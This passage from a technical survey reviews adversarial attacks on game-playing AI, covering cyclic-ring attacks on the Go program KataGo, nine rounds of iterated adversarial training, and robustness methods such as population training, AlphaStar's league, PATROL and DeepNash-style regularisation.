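The last row is evidence against the idea that longer training would make attacks require too much compute. The May 2024 network had trained on cyclic positions for more than three times as long as the May 2023 one, yet an adversary needed only 293 GPU-days of new training to win three quarters of its games. KataGo's training used about 8,000 GPU-days between December 2023 and May 2024, though nearly all of that went to ordinary games.

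The big adversary's lower training compute doesn't show that KataGo was becoming easier to attack. The big adversary trained for more steps than the adversary that attacked the May 2023 network (216 million compared with 168 million), so each step must have used less compute. Its coarser curriculum may have meant fewer games against slow, deeply searching victims. It also started from the earlier adversary, which had taken 3,378 GPU-days to train. An attacker who can download that earlier adversary needs compute only for the new training, but one who starts from nothing would probably need much more.

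Tseng and colleagues' chart for the May 2024 network compares three cyclic adversaries but leaves out the gift adversary. It therefore doesn't show whether the positions Wu added in February had corrected the mistake that the gift adversary exploits.

### What a public training run can show

Even without a controlled experiment, the attacks prove that KataGo was still exploitable after more than a year of training on cyclic positions.

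There is also good evidence that the added positions made the original adversary less effective. Years of ordinary self-play had not fixed the problem before Wu added them. Afterwards, the adversary's win rate fell against three network designs, at about the same rate relative to the amount of training data. Wang and colleagues also found that KataGo's internal response to cyclic positions changed more after the repair began than over similar periods of ordinary training. Nobody trained a matching network without the positions, so we can't say exactly how much of the improvement came from them, but ordinary training is unlikely to explain it.

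Successive repaired networks are much harder to compare. Between May 2023 and May 2024, KataGo changed its network design, trained on more games and received new positions from several sources. The attackers also changed their starting points and curricula. The rise from 47% to 65% to 75% at 4,096 visits could mean that the attackers got better, that the new networks were weaker against rings, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to attack all the networks with the same method and amount of compute.

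The run also did not test what a larger share of special games would do. Wu kept the share very small because he wanted to fix the problem without making KataGo worse at normal games. Volunteers have recently been uploading about 408,000 training games a week, and 0.08% of that is about 330 games. Tseng and colleagues used a far larger share in their nine rounds of attack and defence.

The run also does not test training against a live adversary, which could respond to each of the victim's defences. A stored position shows only how far an earlier attack had progressed, and KataGo has to find the best continuation for both sides from there. If it misjudges the attacker's chances as well as its own, it may never find the next variation of the attack.

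The December 2023 KataGo network still beat the original adversary, so it had not returned to an old weakness as the rock-paper-scissors victim did. The old positions stayed in its training, and most of its games were still ordinary self-play. The repair failed because KataGo's defence did not extend to new variations of the attack, and training against a mixture of past opponents would not necessarily fix that.

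After more than a year of this training, KataGo had learned to resist the attacks it saw but still lost most of its games to an attack that used a larger ring. A few hundred games a week were probably too few to teach a complete defence. Still, a network trained on examples is supposed to generalise from them, and a human needs very few to understand that a surrounded ring is in danger.

### KataGo since 2024

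KataGo's developers have since changed its search in ways that may help with particular blind spots. The release notes leading up to KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe an option from April 2025 that applies when a pass would end the game. If the search has enough visits, the option makes it examine both passing and playing on. It is on by default when people play against KataGo or use it for analysis. This addresses the kind of position that the passing trick exploited and still lets KataGo pass.

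In October 2025, KataGo's developers released an experimental feature, off by default, that lets the program reuse what its search finds during an analysis. If a user explores a line of play and the search finds a move it had missed, KataGo is more likely to take that move into account when the user returns to an earlier position. This could help someone analysing a cyclic attack, but it doesn't change the network.

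The biggest change came in 2026, when KataGo's developers began switching self-play to transformers, the type of network used in modern language models. According to KataGo's training log, the first official release to support transformers appeared in July, and the switch began in August, when the developers uploaded the first ones to the public run. In September they wrote that training was fast and healthy, but that the new networks were probably weaker than they should be because of problems in training.

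The log covers strength, speed and software updates, but not cyclic positions or tests against trained adversaries. KataGo's public ratings don't measure resistance to such adversaries either, because they come only from games between KataGo networks. By September 2026 the run had played more than two million of these rating games. Using varied networks reduces the risk of misleading rock-paper-scissors results, but none of them was trained specifically to beat the network being rated. The June 2022 network had an excellent rating when Wang and colleagues attacked it.

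The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked was from May 2024, so their results don't show whether the current transformers are vulnerable. Changing the type of network doesn't guarantee safety, since a transformer that they trained themselves also lost to cyclic attacks. But KataGo's new networks were trained differently, so they may behave differently. A useful test would be to freeze a current network and train two adversaries against it, one starting from the big adversary and one from an early version that had not yet learned to use rings.

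## Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

KataGo's public training used very few adversarial positions and no live adversary. Tseng and colleagues tested a more thorough repair. They started with the June 2022 network, which had no protection against the cyclic attack, and ran the full loop of attack and repair nine times.

### One round

Each round began with the defence step, so the first victim trained against the original cyclic adversary. A new adversary then started from the previous one's parameters and trained to beat the new victim.

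In the defence step, the victim played 18% of its games against the frozen adversary. These games supplied roughly 10% of its training data, because the victim learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary. Tseng and colleagues chose this share after preliminary runs. When adversary games supplied 20% or more of the data, the victim often became much weaker at ordinary Go. When they supplied 5% or less, it learned the defence more slowly.

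Each defence step ended when the victim's win rate levelled off, and each attack step ended when the adversary either won most of its games at a chosen search depth or used up its compute budget. The depth the adversaries reached in training varied a lot, as the table shows.

| Round | Victim's training (GPU-days) | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Victim's deepest search while the adversary trained (visits) | What the adversary puts inside the ring |
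|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 | a small living group |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 | a very large group |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 | – |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 | a small group at the edge of its own territory |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 | the same |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 | the same |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 | a group with up to three kos |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 | a group that usually has one ko |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 | a small diamond |

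A ko is a spot where the players could capture single stones back and forth forever if the rules allowed it. The ninth adversary's purpose was to test the ninth victim, and no victim trained against it.

### Three criteria of robustness

Tseng and colleagues judged the result by three criteria. One is *human robustness*, which means that the program doesn't make game-losing blunders that a person would avoid. The definition supposes an observer who knows everything about the game and can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is not human-robust if that person, without the benefit of hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. The word "deliberately" rules out luck. For example, some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which can happen to spoil an attack.

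*Training-compute robustness* is the least compute needed to train an adversary that uses no more compute per move than the victim and wins a given share of games against it. An experiment gives only an upper bound, because nobody can try every way of training an adversary. For an adversary that wins half its games, the bound is never more than the compute used to train the victim, because a copy of the victim would win half.

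*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly the victim's results improve when it searches longer before each move. The researchers compared each adversary with a copy of the victim that always used 512 visits. If the victim needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat this copy, extra search is a poor defence against the attack.

### What the victims learned to beat

With 256 visits per move, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training with. The victims also beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. This differs from the rock-paper-scissors loop, where each repair brought back an old weakness.

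A likely reason is that the victims kept their old training data. KataGo trains on a sample from a large window of recent games, and in this experiment the window held the games from every previous round. The victim therefore trained against a mixture of all its past adversaries, much as in fictitious play. Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned this, but they think it helped.

Although the adversaries' old data dropped out of their smaller window, they too could still beat the victims from earlier rounds. Both sides were improving rather than cycling through the same strategies.

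Even against familiar attacks, victims rarely reached a 100% win rate, although the adversaries played badly by any normal standard. Victims with only 4 visits kept losing. In the last round, the victim won about 97% of its games at 300 visits throughout training, but its win rate at 8 visits rose only from 49% to 74% after 85 GPU-days, the longest defence step of the nine. Much of its success therefore came from looking ahead, and the network itself had learned the defence less well.

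The repair also reduced playing strength somewhat. At 4,096 visits each, the original June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the ninth victim, which was still clearly superhuman.

### The ninth adversary

The ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the ninth victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The introduction to Tseng and colleagues' paper gives 90% without stating the number of visits, which must be much lower. In training, the adversary had to win 90% of its games at 256 visits before it faced the victim at 512, so the figure probably comes from games at about that many visits.

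These results are unimpressive as a measure of exploitability, because a copy of the victim would do better than 42% and the original network's 66% beats the adversary's 59%. But the original network wins by playing Go well. The adversary wins with a much smaller network and only 600 visits per move, using a strategy that a person could easily counter by capturing the stones inside the ring in time. The ninth victim therefore fails the test of human robustness even at 65,536 visits.

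The adversary won games at that depth even though it had never trained against more than 512 visits. The original adversary had trained against KataGo at up to 131,072. More training against deeper search might have raised the 42%, so that figure is not necessarily the limit of what an attacker could do.

Tseng and colleagues put the ninth adversary's training at 7,337 GPU-days, 26% of the 28,296 used for the ninth victim. Both totals include the original adversary and the first eight rounds of attack, because the victim trained against those adversaries and the ninth adversary was built on them. The 7,337 GPU-days therefore apply to an attacker who has to repeat the whole series. An attacker who already has the eighth adversary needs only the ninth attack step, which took 1,005 GPU-days, less than 4% of the victim's total.

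### Attackers from outside the loop

A real attacker probably wouldn't have access to the victims from the intermediate rounds, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against only the finished ninth victim.

The researchers started one adversary from an early version of the original that didn't yet use rings, but it still learned a cyclic attack. They named it the *atari adversary* because it leaves many of its stones in atari, meaning that the victim could capture them on its next move. It leads the victim to build a ring held together by *bamboo joints*. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a gap between them. It is normally a safe connection, because if the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays at the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to cut one of the joints. The victim connects it, which fills the ring's last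 liberty, and the adversary captures everything. The victim could have saved itself by capturing one of the stones in atari.

This adversary won 81% of its games against the victim at 512 visits. Its training took 1,401 GPU-days, less than 5% of the victim's total. After 500 GPU-days it was already winning over 60% of games against the victim at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the unrepaired network. So nine rounds of repair did not slow down an attack on a victim that searches this little, even though 256 visits is enough for superhuman play.

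The other outside adversary started from the fully trained original adversary and needed just 211 GPU-days of new training to win 91% of its games at 512 visits. It begins by passing several times, which works only because a setting prevents the victim from passing in reply and winning immediately. The researchers expect that without this setting the adversary would have found another cyclic attack.

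These adversaries used slightly more visits than the victim, 600 compared with 512, but they weren't winning by searching more. The atari adversary won 13% of its games with no search, and the other did as well with 64 visits as with 600.

When the victim searched more deeply, at 4,096 visits, the atari adversary won only 4% of its games and the other adversary 5%. The original adversary had won 97% against the unrepaired network at this depth, so the repair made the program harder for outsiders to attack. On the project's page, *Iterated adversarial training*, the researchers conclude that the victim is easy to attack until it uses a lot of search.

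It is difficult to say how much harder this is. Both adversaries had stopped improving by the end of training, but they may not have reached their limit. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Such a strategy also exists against the ninth victim, since the ninth adversary found one. It may have succeeded because it had more training or because it started from adversaries that already worked against earlier victims. Keeping the intermediate victims secret might therefore give a developer some protection, though two failed attacks are weak evidence for this.

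### Why adversaries 5, 6 and 8 looked weak

The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against their own victims when the victims used 16 or more visits. On its own, this result could suggest that adversarial training had started to work and that the ninth victim was an unlucky exception.

Tseng and colleagues think the fifth, sixth and eighth attacks fell short because the adversaries were undertrained. Training had become slow, so the team halted the fifth attack early and gave the sixth and eighth only about 300 GPU-days each. None of the three adversaries trained against a victim that used more than 32 visits. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat all nine victims, even when they used 4,096 visits. The fifth, sixth and eighth victims therefore had a serious weakness that their own adversaries did not find.

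Those victims might still have been harder to attack, in that a successful adversary took longer to train. The ninth adversary did improve faster in training than the three weak ones. But the researchers find it equally plausible that the weak adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that worked a little.

The sixth, seventh and ninth victims each trained against a weak adversary that had posed little threat to the previous victim. Tseng and colleagues doubt that this taught them much, so some of the nine rounds may have done little to improve the defence.

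### What a round costs

The nine attack steps took 5,114 GPU-days in total and the nine defence steps took 282, so attacking used about 18 times as much compute as defending. The first victim needed 14 GPU-days to reach its best win rate against an adversary that had taken 2,223 GPU-days to train.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers, although these numbers seem at first to favour the defender. A developer can train only against attacks that someone has already found, and so has to find attacks as well as train against them. An attacker needs only one successful attack and can wait until the developer has stopped training.

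Each round took about 600 GPU-days on average. A hundred rounds would take 60,000 GPU-days, about 1.4 times the compute used for all of KataGo's training up to May 2024, and training adversaries would account for almost 95% of the 60,000. If attacks needed a tenth of the compute, the same 60,000 GPU-days would be enough for nearly seven times as many rounds. Reducing the compute used for defence would barely increase the number of rounds.

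The researchers estimate that they wasted 420 GPU-days in the fourth round by first training the adversary against an unfinished version of the victim. They then found that the adversary did better if it started against the finished victim with very little search. They also suggest *latent adversarial training*, which disturbs a network's internal signals directly and so avoids the work of finding inputs that would cause the disturbance. No one has yet shown that this would teach a Go program to defend against real attacks.

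### A concept or a list of shapes

All nine adversaries and both outside ones used rings, varying the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say these changes make almost no difference to how hard the attack is for a person to stop, but they were enough to beat the victims. A person who understands why one ring is in danger can usually recognise the danger in another. If the victims had learned this concept, a new adversary would have had to find a different kind of weakness.

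The victims' dependence on search also suggests that they had not grasped the concept. A network that had grasped it should recognise a surrounded ring with very little search, particularly one built by the adversary it had just trained against, but the ninth victim often didn't.

The victims must also have learned something about rings beyond a list of memorised shapes, because they improved against an attack they hadn't seen. Tseng and colleagues tested them against the continuous adversary, which had trained separately to beat KataGo's December 2023 network. The first four victims did progressively better against it, and it won only 5% of its games against the ninth. The continuous adversary is an easy test in some ways, though, since it builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time and may depend on quirks of the network it trained against.

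The victims may have learned an incomplete concept. Their defence covered rings similar to the ones they had seen, including some new ones, but adversaries found rings it didn't cover. This fits the changes Wang and colleagues found in the neurons of KataGo's repaired networks.

After the fourth round, the victims stopped improving against the continuous adversary. This kind of training may have reached its limit, or the victims may have run out of good examples to learn from, since the fifth and sixth adversaries were weak. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is unclear whether more rounds would help.

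The adversaries seem to have generalised better than the victims. The ninth adversary won 36% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, although it had never played that network before and KataGo's developers had repaired it in a different way.

### Is the type of network to blame?

Perhaps the victims couldn't learn the concept because of how their networks process the board. KataGo's networks at the time were *convolutional*, meaning each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so the network needs many layers to combine information about a large ring. This would fit David Wu's suspicion that the network evaluates a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone.

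A transformer can combine information from the whole board in every layer. Tseng and colleagues trained one with 16 layers on its own self-play games, using 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it is slightly stronger than the best human players at 65,536 visits. At a similar setting, it won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, though it had trained only against a convolutional network. After 409 GPU-days of further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The new version also beat a small convolutional network that the researchers had trained in the same way for comparison, so the weakness it exploited wasn't peculiar to transformers.

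The transformer was still vulnerable on a 13×13 board, where it should have done better if the problem were that 16 layers are too few to analyse a large ring. The researchers also built a ring on an 11×11 board in a position that Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. They acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might not have the problem.

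Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more encouraging result with ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. They trained a ten-block ResTNet and a ten-block purely convolutional network on the same million games between strong human players, and tested both on 24 games from Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary. They report an "attack probability" of 70.44% for the convolutional network and 23.91% for ResTNet. ResTNet also judged the rings more accurately, with a mean squared error of 1.07 compared with 2.58.

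The type of network therefore seems to affect how serious the weakness is. But the adversary in the 24 games had trained against KataGo, so the lower figure shows resistance only to a known attack. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost only 2.5% of its games to that adversary at 512 visits, but a retrained version of the adversary then beat it.

Ju and colleagues' convolutional network did badly on rings even though it learned from human games rather than self-play. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, but large surrounded rings are rare in both kinds of training, so a lack of examples may matter more than self-play itself.

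Neither experiment combined a new type of network with repeated adversarial training. The transformer had no adversarial training, so its defeat doesn't show how well a transformer would generalise from nine rounds of attacks. A transformer might learn the concept from fewer examples than a convolutional network needs.

### How pessimistic to be

Tseng and colleagues write that robust Go programs may be possible but will probably require significant design changes. Go should be a favourable case, since the rules are fixed, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the program is far stronger than any human. If repeated attempts to fix the program fail here, they argue, robustness will probably be harder to achieve in more open-ended settings.

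The researchers also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. KataGo's public training supports this. After its developer added positions from the gift and continuous adversaries, the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to no wins in 200 games, and the continuous adversary's fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. The researchers therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a program.

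These two views are compatible if the collection of attacks would have to be very large. A smaller collection could be enough if the victim learned more from each attack, and Tseng and colleagues recommend working on this as well as on attacks that need less compute. The nine rounds are a poor guide to the size required, because each adversary was developed from the previous one and several were weak. With the same compute, the victims might have learned more from nine strong adversaries with different starting points.

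The pessimistic view has better support as a claim about current methods. Every repaired victim lost to some later adversary, and the final victim lost most of its games at 512 visits to adversaries trained for a small fraction of its own compute. The evidence doesn't show that the supply of cyclic attacks is endless, or that a victim would have to see all of them. Developers could investigate both questions by keeping a varied set of attacks out of training and testing each new victim against them. If victims kept improving against those attacks as the training collection grew, more rounds would be worthwhile. If their results levelled off even with strong adversaries, developers would need a different method, such as training against a whole population of opponents or letting the victim keep learning while under attack.

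## Experiments with many opponents and with equilibrium-seeking training

Each round of repair in Go added one new adversary derived from the previous one, so the victim trained against a narrow range of attacks. Many separately trained opponents might offer more variety. Training that aims directly for a Nash equilibrium might make collecting attacks unnecessary. Researchers have tried both ideas in other games.

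### Populations of opponents in two small games

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) suspected that earlier repairs failed because the victim was trained against too few kinds of adversary. They trained a victim against a population of $n$ opponents. The opponents had the same network design and goal, and differed only in their random starting parameters. Training followed the repair loop, with all $n$ opponents in place of a single adversary.

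Every opponent trained for as many steps as the victim, so a population of $n$ opponents took $n+1$ times as much training as self-play. Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues had earlier trained robots against populations of adversaries that disturbed the robots' surroundings, and found that adding adversaries soon stopped helping. Czempin and Gleave thought this might be partly because those adversaries shared a fixed number of training steps.

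The experiments used two zero-sum games. In *Laser Tag*, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. In *Simple Push*, one of two landmarks is the target, and only one player, the defender, knows which. The other player, the aggressor, scores more when it is near the target and the defender is far away.

The usual attack didn't work in Simple Push until the researchers added a channel through which each player could send the other one of 50 symbols. The symbols don't affect the rules or the score, and a perfect player would ignore them. With fewer than 25 symbols, the attack still failed. This supports Gleave and colleagues' suspicion that a victim is easier to confuse when the adversary controls more of what the victim observes.

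All victims trained for 25 million steps. The researchers then froze them and trained new attackers for 50 million steps, usually three against each of five victims. The test was fair because these attackers had played no part in the victims' training.

In Laser Tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outscore a self-play victim. The results varied widely, and some self-play victims were hard to attack. Victims trained against 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents generally took longer to beat as the number of opponents grew, but the gains shrank. Against victims trained with 80 opponents, attackers needed almost twice as many steps as against self-play victims. Attackers that kept training still outscored these victims on average.

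This is a small improvement for the extra compute. The victim and its 80 opponents trained for about 2 billion steps in total, while an attacker needed fewer than 30 million. That is less than 1.5% of the total, whereas attacking a self-play victim took up to 60% as many steps as training the victim.

After about 20 million steps, attackers began to do worse against self-play victims, while those facing population-trained victims kept improving. Czempin and Gleave therefore describe self-play as more robust to attackers that continue training. But a real attacker could save its best version and use that one. The decline is evidence that the attacker's training was unstable, and we can infer little from it about how weak the victim was.

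The comparison with self-play in Laser Tag also changes two things at once, because the population-trained victim plays against many opponents instead of one, and those opponents are separate networks instead of a copy of the victim. Training a victim against one separate opponent would have shown how much the number of opponents matters. The trend from 20 to 80 opponents doesn't have this problem, but it is noisy.

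In Simple Push, the researchers tried to protect the aggressor because it was the easier side to attack. Attackers playing the defender earned almost twice as much reward against a self-play aggressor as its normal opponent did. When the aggressor had trained against 2, 4, 8 or 16 opponents, attackers needed at least 25 million steps to do better than those opponents, and the attack was still not especially strong after 50 million.

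Two opponents protected the aggressor as well as 16 did. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push allows only a few broad strategies, whereas Laser Tag allows more variation. The weakness may also have been unusually easy to fix, since the victim only had to learn to ignore meaningless symbols. Self-play in this game already used a separate network for each side, which amounts to a population of one, so adding the second opponent does seem to be what protected the aggressor here.

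### AlphaStar's league

The opponents in those populations all had the same goal, and any variety among them came from chance. In AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for StarCraft II, the members of the population have different jobs. The *main agents* train to beat every opponent. The *main exploiters* train only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses. The *league exploiters* look for weaknesses across the whole population, which DeepMind called the league. Frozen copies of all three groups stay in the league as opponents, and the main agents play more often against those they tend to lose to.

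A main exploiter has the same role as the adversary in the repair loop, but the main agent keeps learning while the exploiter trains. The main agent also keeps playing against old exploiters, so it is less likely to forget how to beat them.

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the highest rank for human players. This rank measures how well it plays against people, who can't practise for millions of games against a frozen copy. KataGo was also far stronger than most of its human opponents before Wang and colleagues attacked it. StarCraft II is too large for anyone to compute an agent's exploitability exactly, and an exploiter's win rate gives only a lower bound on the exploitability of the version of the main agent it played. To test the finished program, researchers would have to freeze it and train new exploiters against it.

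### PATROL

A league needs many agents, but Guo and colleagues designed PATROL (2023) to approach an equilibrium with only a few. It keeps $K$ policies for each player, with $K=2$ in the main experiments, and repeats two steps:

1. For each policy, find the opponent in the current population that does best against it.
2. Train the policy against that opponent for a limited number of updates.

At the end, all the policies play each other, and the strongest one for each side becomes the final agent.

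Guo and colleagues prove that the method converges to an approximate equilibrium, assuming the network's estimate of future rewards is a smooth function and the learning rate is bounded. The guarantee covers games in which both players act at the same time, so it doesn't apply to Go. It also doesn't imply any particular win rate, because an agent that plays perfectly can still lose most of its games if the rules favour the other side.

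They first tested PATROL on seven simple games whose equilibria are known. In *matching pennies*, for example, each player chooses heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they don't. PATROL reached the equilibrium in every game. Three versions of self-play and one of fictitious play each settled on a fixed strategy in at most 5 of 14 cases, counting the two players separately. Fictitious play's failure in matching pennies doesn't contradict Robinson's proof, which covers only average strategies.

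The main test used the four robot games that Gleave and colleagues had attacked, a simulated version of Pong, and StarCraft II. Guo and colleagues trained agents with PATROL and with self-play, froze them, and trained new attackers against each one, once with Gleave and colleagues' attack and once with Wu and colleagues' stronger attack. The new attackers won less often against PATROL's agents than against the self-play agents, except in Sumo Ants, where there was no clear difference.

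The attackers also stopped behaving strangely against PATROL's agents. An attacker that wins by lying on the ground is exploiting a fault that ordinary opponents don't, so the return to normal play may mean the attackers could no longer find such faults.

The researchers then compared each attacker with the opponent the victim had trained alongside. Attackers of self-play agents won more often than this original opponent did, which shows that the agents had weaknesses self-play had missed. Attackers of PATROL's agents won less often than the original opponent did, and Guo and colleagues take this as confirmation that the original opponent was already the victim's worst-case opponent, as it would be at an equilibrium.

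That conclusion is too strong. The original opponent plays a legal strategy, so a best response to the agent must do at least as well. An attacker that does worse has not found a best response. In You Shall Not Pass, one of PATROL's agents lost 76% of its games against its original opponent, and the new attackers beat it less often. A harder test would have been to start an attacker from a copy of the original opponent and see whether more training raised its win rate.

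PATROL's agents also did better in ordinary play. In StarCraft II they won about three quarters of their games against self-play agents, though in Pong they won only slightly more than half. In You Shall Not Pass, OpenAI's published agent for one of the two roles won 13% of its games against PATROL's agent and 28% against the self-play agent. Gleave and colleagues' repaired runner, by contrast, got worse against its normal opponent. Training an agent to counter one attack may reduce its skill somewhat, while training it towards an equilibrium should improve its play against all opponents.

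Peng and colleagues' later success with retrained attackers against this defence is a reason for caution, although they attacked through a neutral third party.

### One attacker and a slower victim

Liu and colleagues improved robustness without a population. In their method, timescale separation, the victim faces one attacker at a time but learns much more slowly than the attacker. They first tested it on Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, so they could compute exact best responses and exploitability.

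The victim became least exploitable, and improved fastest, when the attacker played an exact best response before each small update to the victim. Having the attacker just learn faster than the victim took less computation and worked almost as well if the difference in speed was large enough. Training both sides at the same speed worked less well.

For simulated sumo robots, the researchers couldn't compute exact best responses, so they relied on making the victim learn more slowly than the attacker. The victim's score then settled quickly, whereas it kept swinging up and down when both learned at the same speed. A steady score doesn't prove that a victim is robust, because the attacker may have stopped finding new weaknesses. The researchers therefore froze the finished victims and trained new attackers against them using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning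 algorithm that limits how much a policy changes in each update.

Some of the new attackers had only partial control of the opposing robot. At each moment, the robot took the attacker's action with probability 1, 0.7 or 0.3, and otherwise did what the normal opponent would have done. At all three levels, the new attackers scored lower against victims trained with timescale separation than against victims from self-play, fictitious play or training at equal speeds.

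These victims faced one attacker at a time and still became harder for new attackers to beat, so a shortage of simultaneous opponents can't fully explain why repairs fail. How far the victim trains before the attacker can respond also matters. But the test was limited to a single attack algorithm in one family of robot games, and Go adversaries improved greatly when researchers gave them better starting points and more training.

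### DeepNash and the pull of a reference policy

*Regularisation* can also stop a learner from overreacting to its latest opponent, by penalising a policy for moving too far from a reference policy. DeepMind used it in DeepNash, its 2022 program for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identities of each other's pieces.

Suppose move $a$ would earn $q(a)$ on average against the current opponent, and let $\rho$ be the reference policy. A regularised learner chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

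$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull towards $\rho$. The solution is $\pi(a) \propto \rho(a)\,e^{q(a)/\alpha}$. Better moves become more likely, but no move that the reference policy plays ever drops to zero.

In rock-paper-scissors, let $\rho$ play each move a third of the time and let $\alpha = 1$. Against an opponent who always plays rock, paper earns 1, rock 0 and scissors −1. The regularised response plays paper 67% of the time, rock 24% and scissors 9%. If each player in turn learns a regularised response to the other's latest strategy, the strategies change like this:

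| Response | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The pull makes the latest strategy approach equilibrium, so there is no need to save old opponents or draw one at random for each game. Without it, the same procedure would cycle forever with exploitability 1.

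The example is easy because the reference policy is already the equilibrium. In most games it isn't, and training settles on a policy that compromises between winning and staying close to the reference. DeepNash's method therefore uses that policy as the new reference and trains again. Repeating this can move the policy towards an equilibrium that isn't known in advance.

Stratego is too large for anyone to compute DeepNash's exact exploitability. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) lists how earlier research evaluated its agents, and for the Stratego work it lists only approximate exploitability or matches against other players. The paper also reports exact exploitability for DeepNash's training method in smaller games, but those results don't establish how exploitable the finished Stratego program is.

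### Plain self-play in games small enough to solve

Many researchers expected simple self-play to do badly in games with hidden information, because such games often require players to randomise and best responses tend to cycle. They developed versions of fictitious play, double oracle and other methods that have convergence proofs. Rudolph and colleagues tested whether these methods produce less exploitable agents.

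Most earlier comparisons used tiny games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 *information states*, the situations a player can distinguish when choosing a move. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five games with 6 to 27 million information states. One was Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. The others were versions of noughts and crosses and the connection game Hex, played on a 3×3 board, in which players can't see each other's moves.

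They compared seven training methods. For each method in each game, they tried 50 combinations of settings, with three runs of 10 million steps per combination. They then ran each of the best five combinations ten more times with new random seeds. This came to 7,000 runs and more than 345,000 processor-hours.

| Method | Basis | Measured exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG, MMD | self-play with regularisation | lowest overall, and similar to each other |
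| R-NaD | DeepNash's method | occasionally close to the first three, usually worse |
| NFSP | fictitious play | occasionally close to the first three, usually worse |
| PSRO | double oracle | mostly much worse, though some runs solved one Hex game |
| ESCHER | regret minimisation | much worse in every game |

The first three are *policy-gradient* methods, which repeatedly change the policy in the direction that earns more reward. They needed no population, store of past opponents or table of match results, and they did at least as well as the other methods in direct matches.

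This doesn't contradict the theory, since plain self-play without enough regularisation can still cycle. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers used too little of it. PPO has a setting that rewards a policy for keeping its choices random. Its best values in their experiments were 0.05 to 0.2, but the defaults in popular software are 0 to 0.01.

The finding also affects how we interpret the Laser Tag and Simple Push results. Czempin and Gleave trained their agents with PPO from the RLlib software library. Rudolph and colleagues report that RLlib's default for this setting is 0. If Czempin and Gleave kept the default, their self-play victims may have been easier to exploit than necessary, and better settings might have achieved some of what the population did with much less computation.

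Methods based on past opponents did poorly partly because averaging over those opponents was slow, even with exact best responses and no neural networks. Rudolph and colleagues also ran versions without networks, which store a separate strategy for each information state. After 512 rounds in the four board games, fictitious play had solved one Hex game in which the first player can always win. In the other three, its exploitability was between about 60 and 580 times that of CFR+. For each decision, CFR+ keeps a running total of how much better each move would have done, and gives more weight to moves with higher totals.

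The policy-gradient agents were also exploitable. In a check of their software, the researchers estimated MMD's exploitability at about 0.14 in one version of noughts and crosses and 0.20 in one version of Hex. A strong attacker would still win clearly more often than it lost against such an agent.

Rudolph and colleagues say they have not established their hypothesis. Four of the five games are similar, and the researchers tested only the original versions of PSRO and NFSP, which have dozens of variants. In preliminary runs, all the methods were still improving after 10 million steps. A method that trains a new policy from scratch in every round might need many more steps before its advantages appear.

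They also chose the best settings by measuring exploitability exactly, which nobody can do for Go. KataGo's developers would have to estimate exploitability by training adversaries against each version, and a weak adversary could make bad settings look good.

Later results don't all favor PPO-style training. *BluffJAX* (2026), which presents a software library for games with hidden information, tested PPO combined with fictitious play in two-player Texas hold'em. Despite training on twice as many samples, the combination usually failed to break even against ReBeL, which also searches ahead during play. These matches were against one opponent, so they don't measure exploitability.

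It is also unclear how much regularisation would help in Go. Regularisation prevents the cycling that comes from reacting too strongly to an opponent, and it keeps a policy from abandoning moves too early. But KataGo's problem with rings seems to come from a lack of examples, and adding randomness to its moves wouldn't necessarily lead it to a long, precise plan for surrounding a ring. Random moves reach unusual positions much more easily in games on a 3×3 board.

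### How many opponents would be enough

Czempin and Gleave don't know how the required population size grows as games become more complex. If it grows in proportion to the number of possible positions, the method is infeasible for a game like Go. They think it more likely depends on the number of broad strategies, which can be small even in a complicated video game and large in a game that looks simple.

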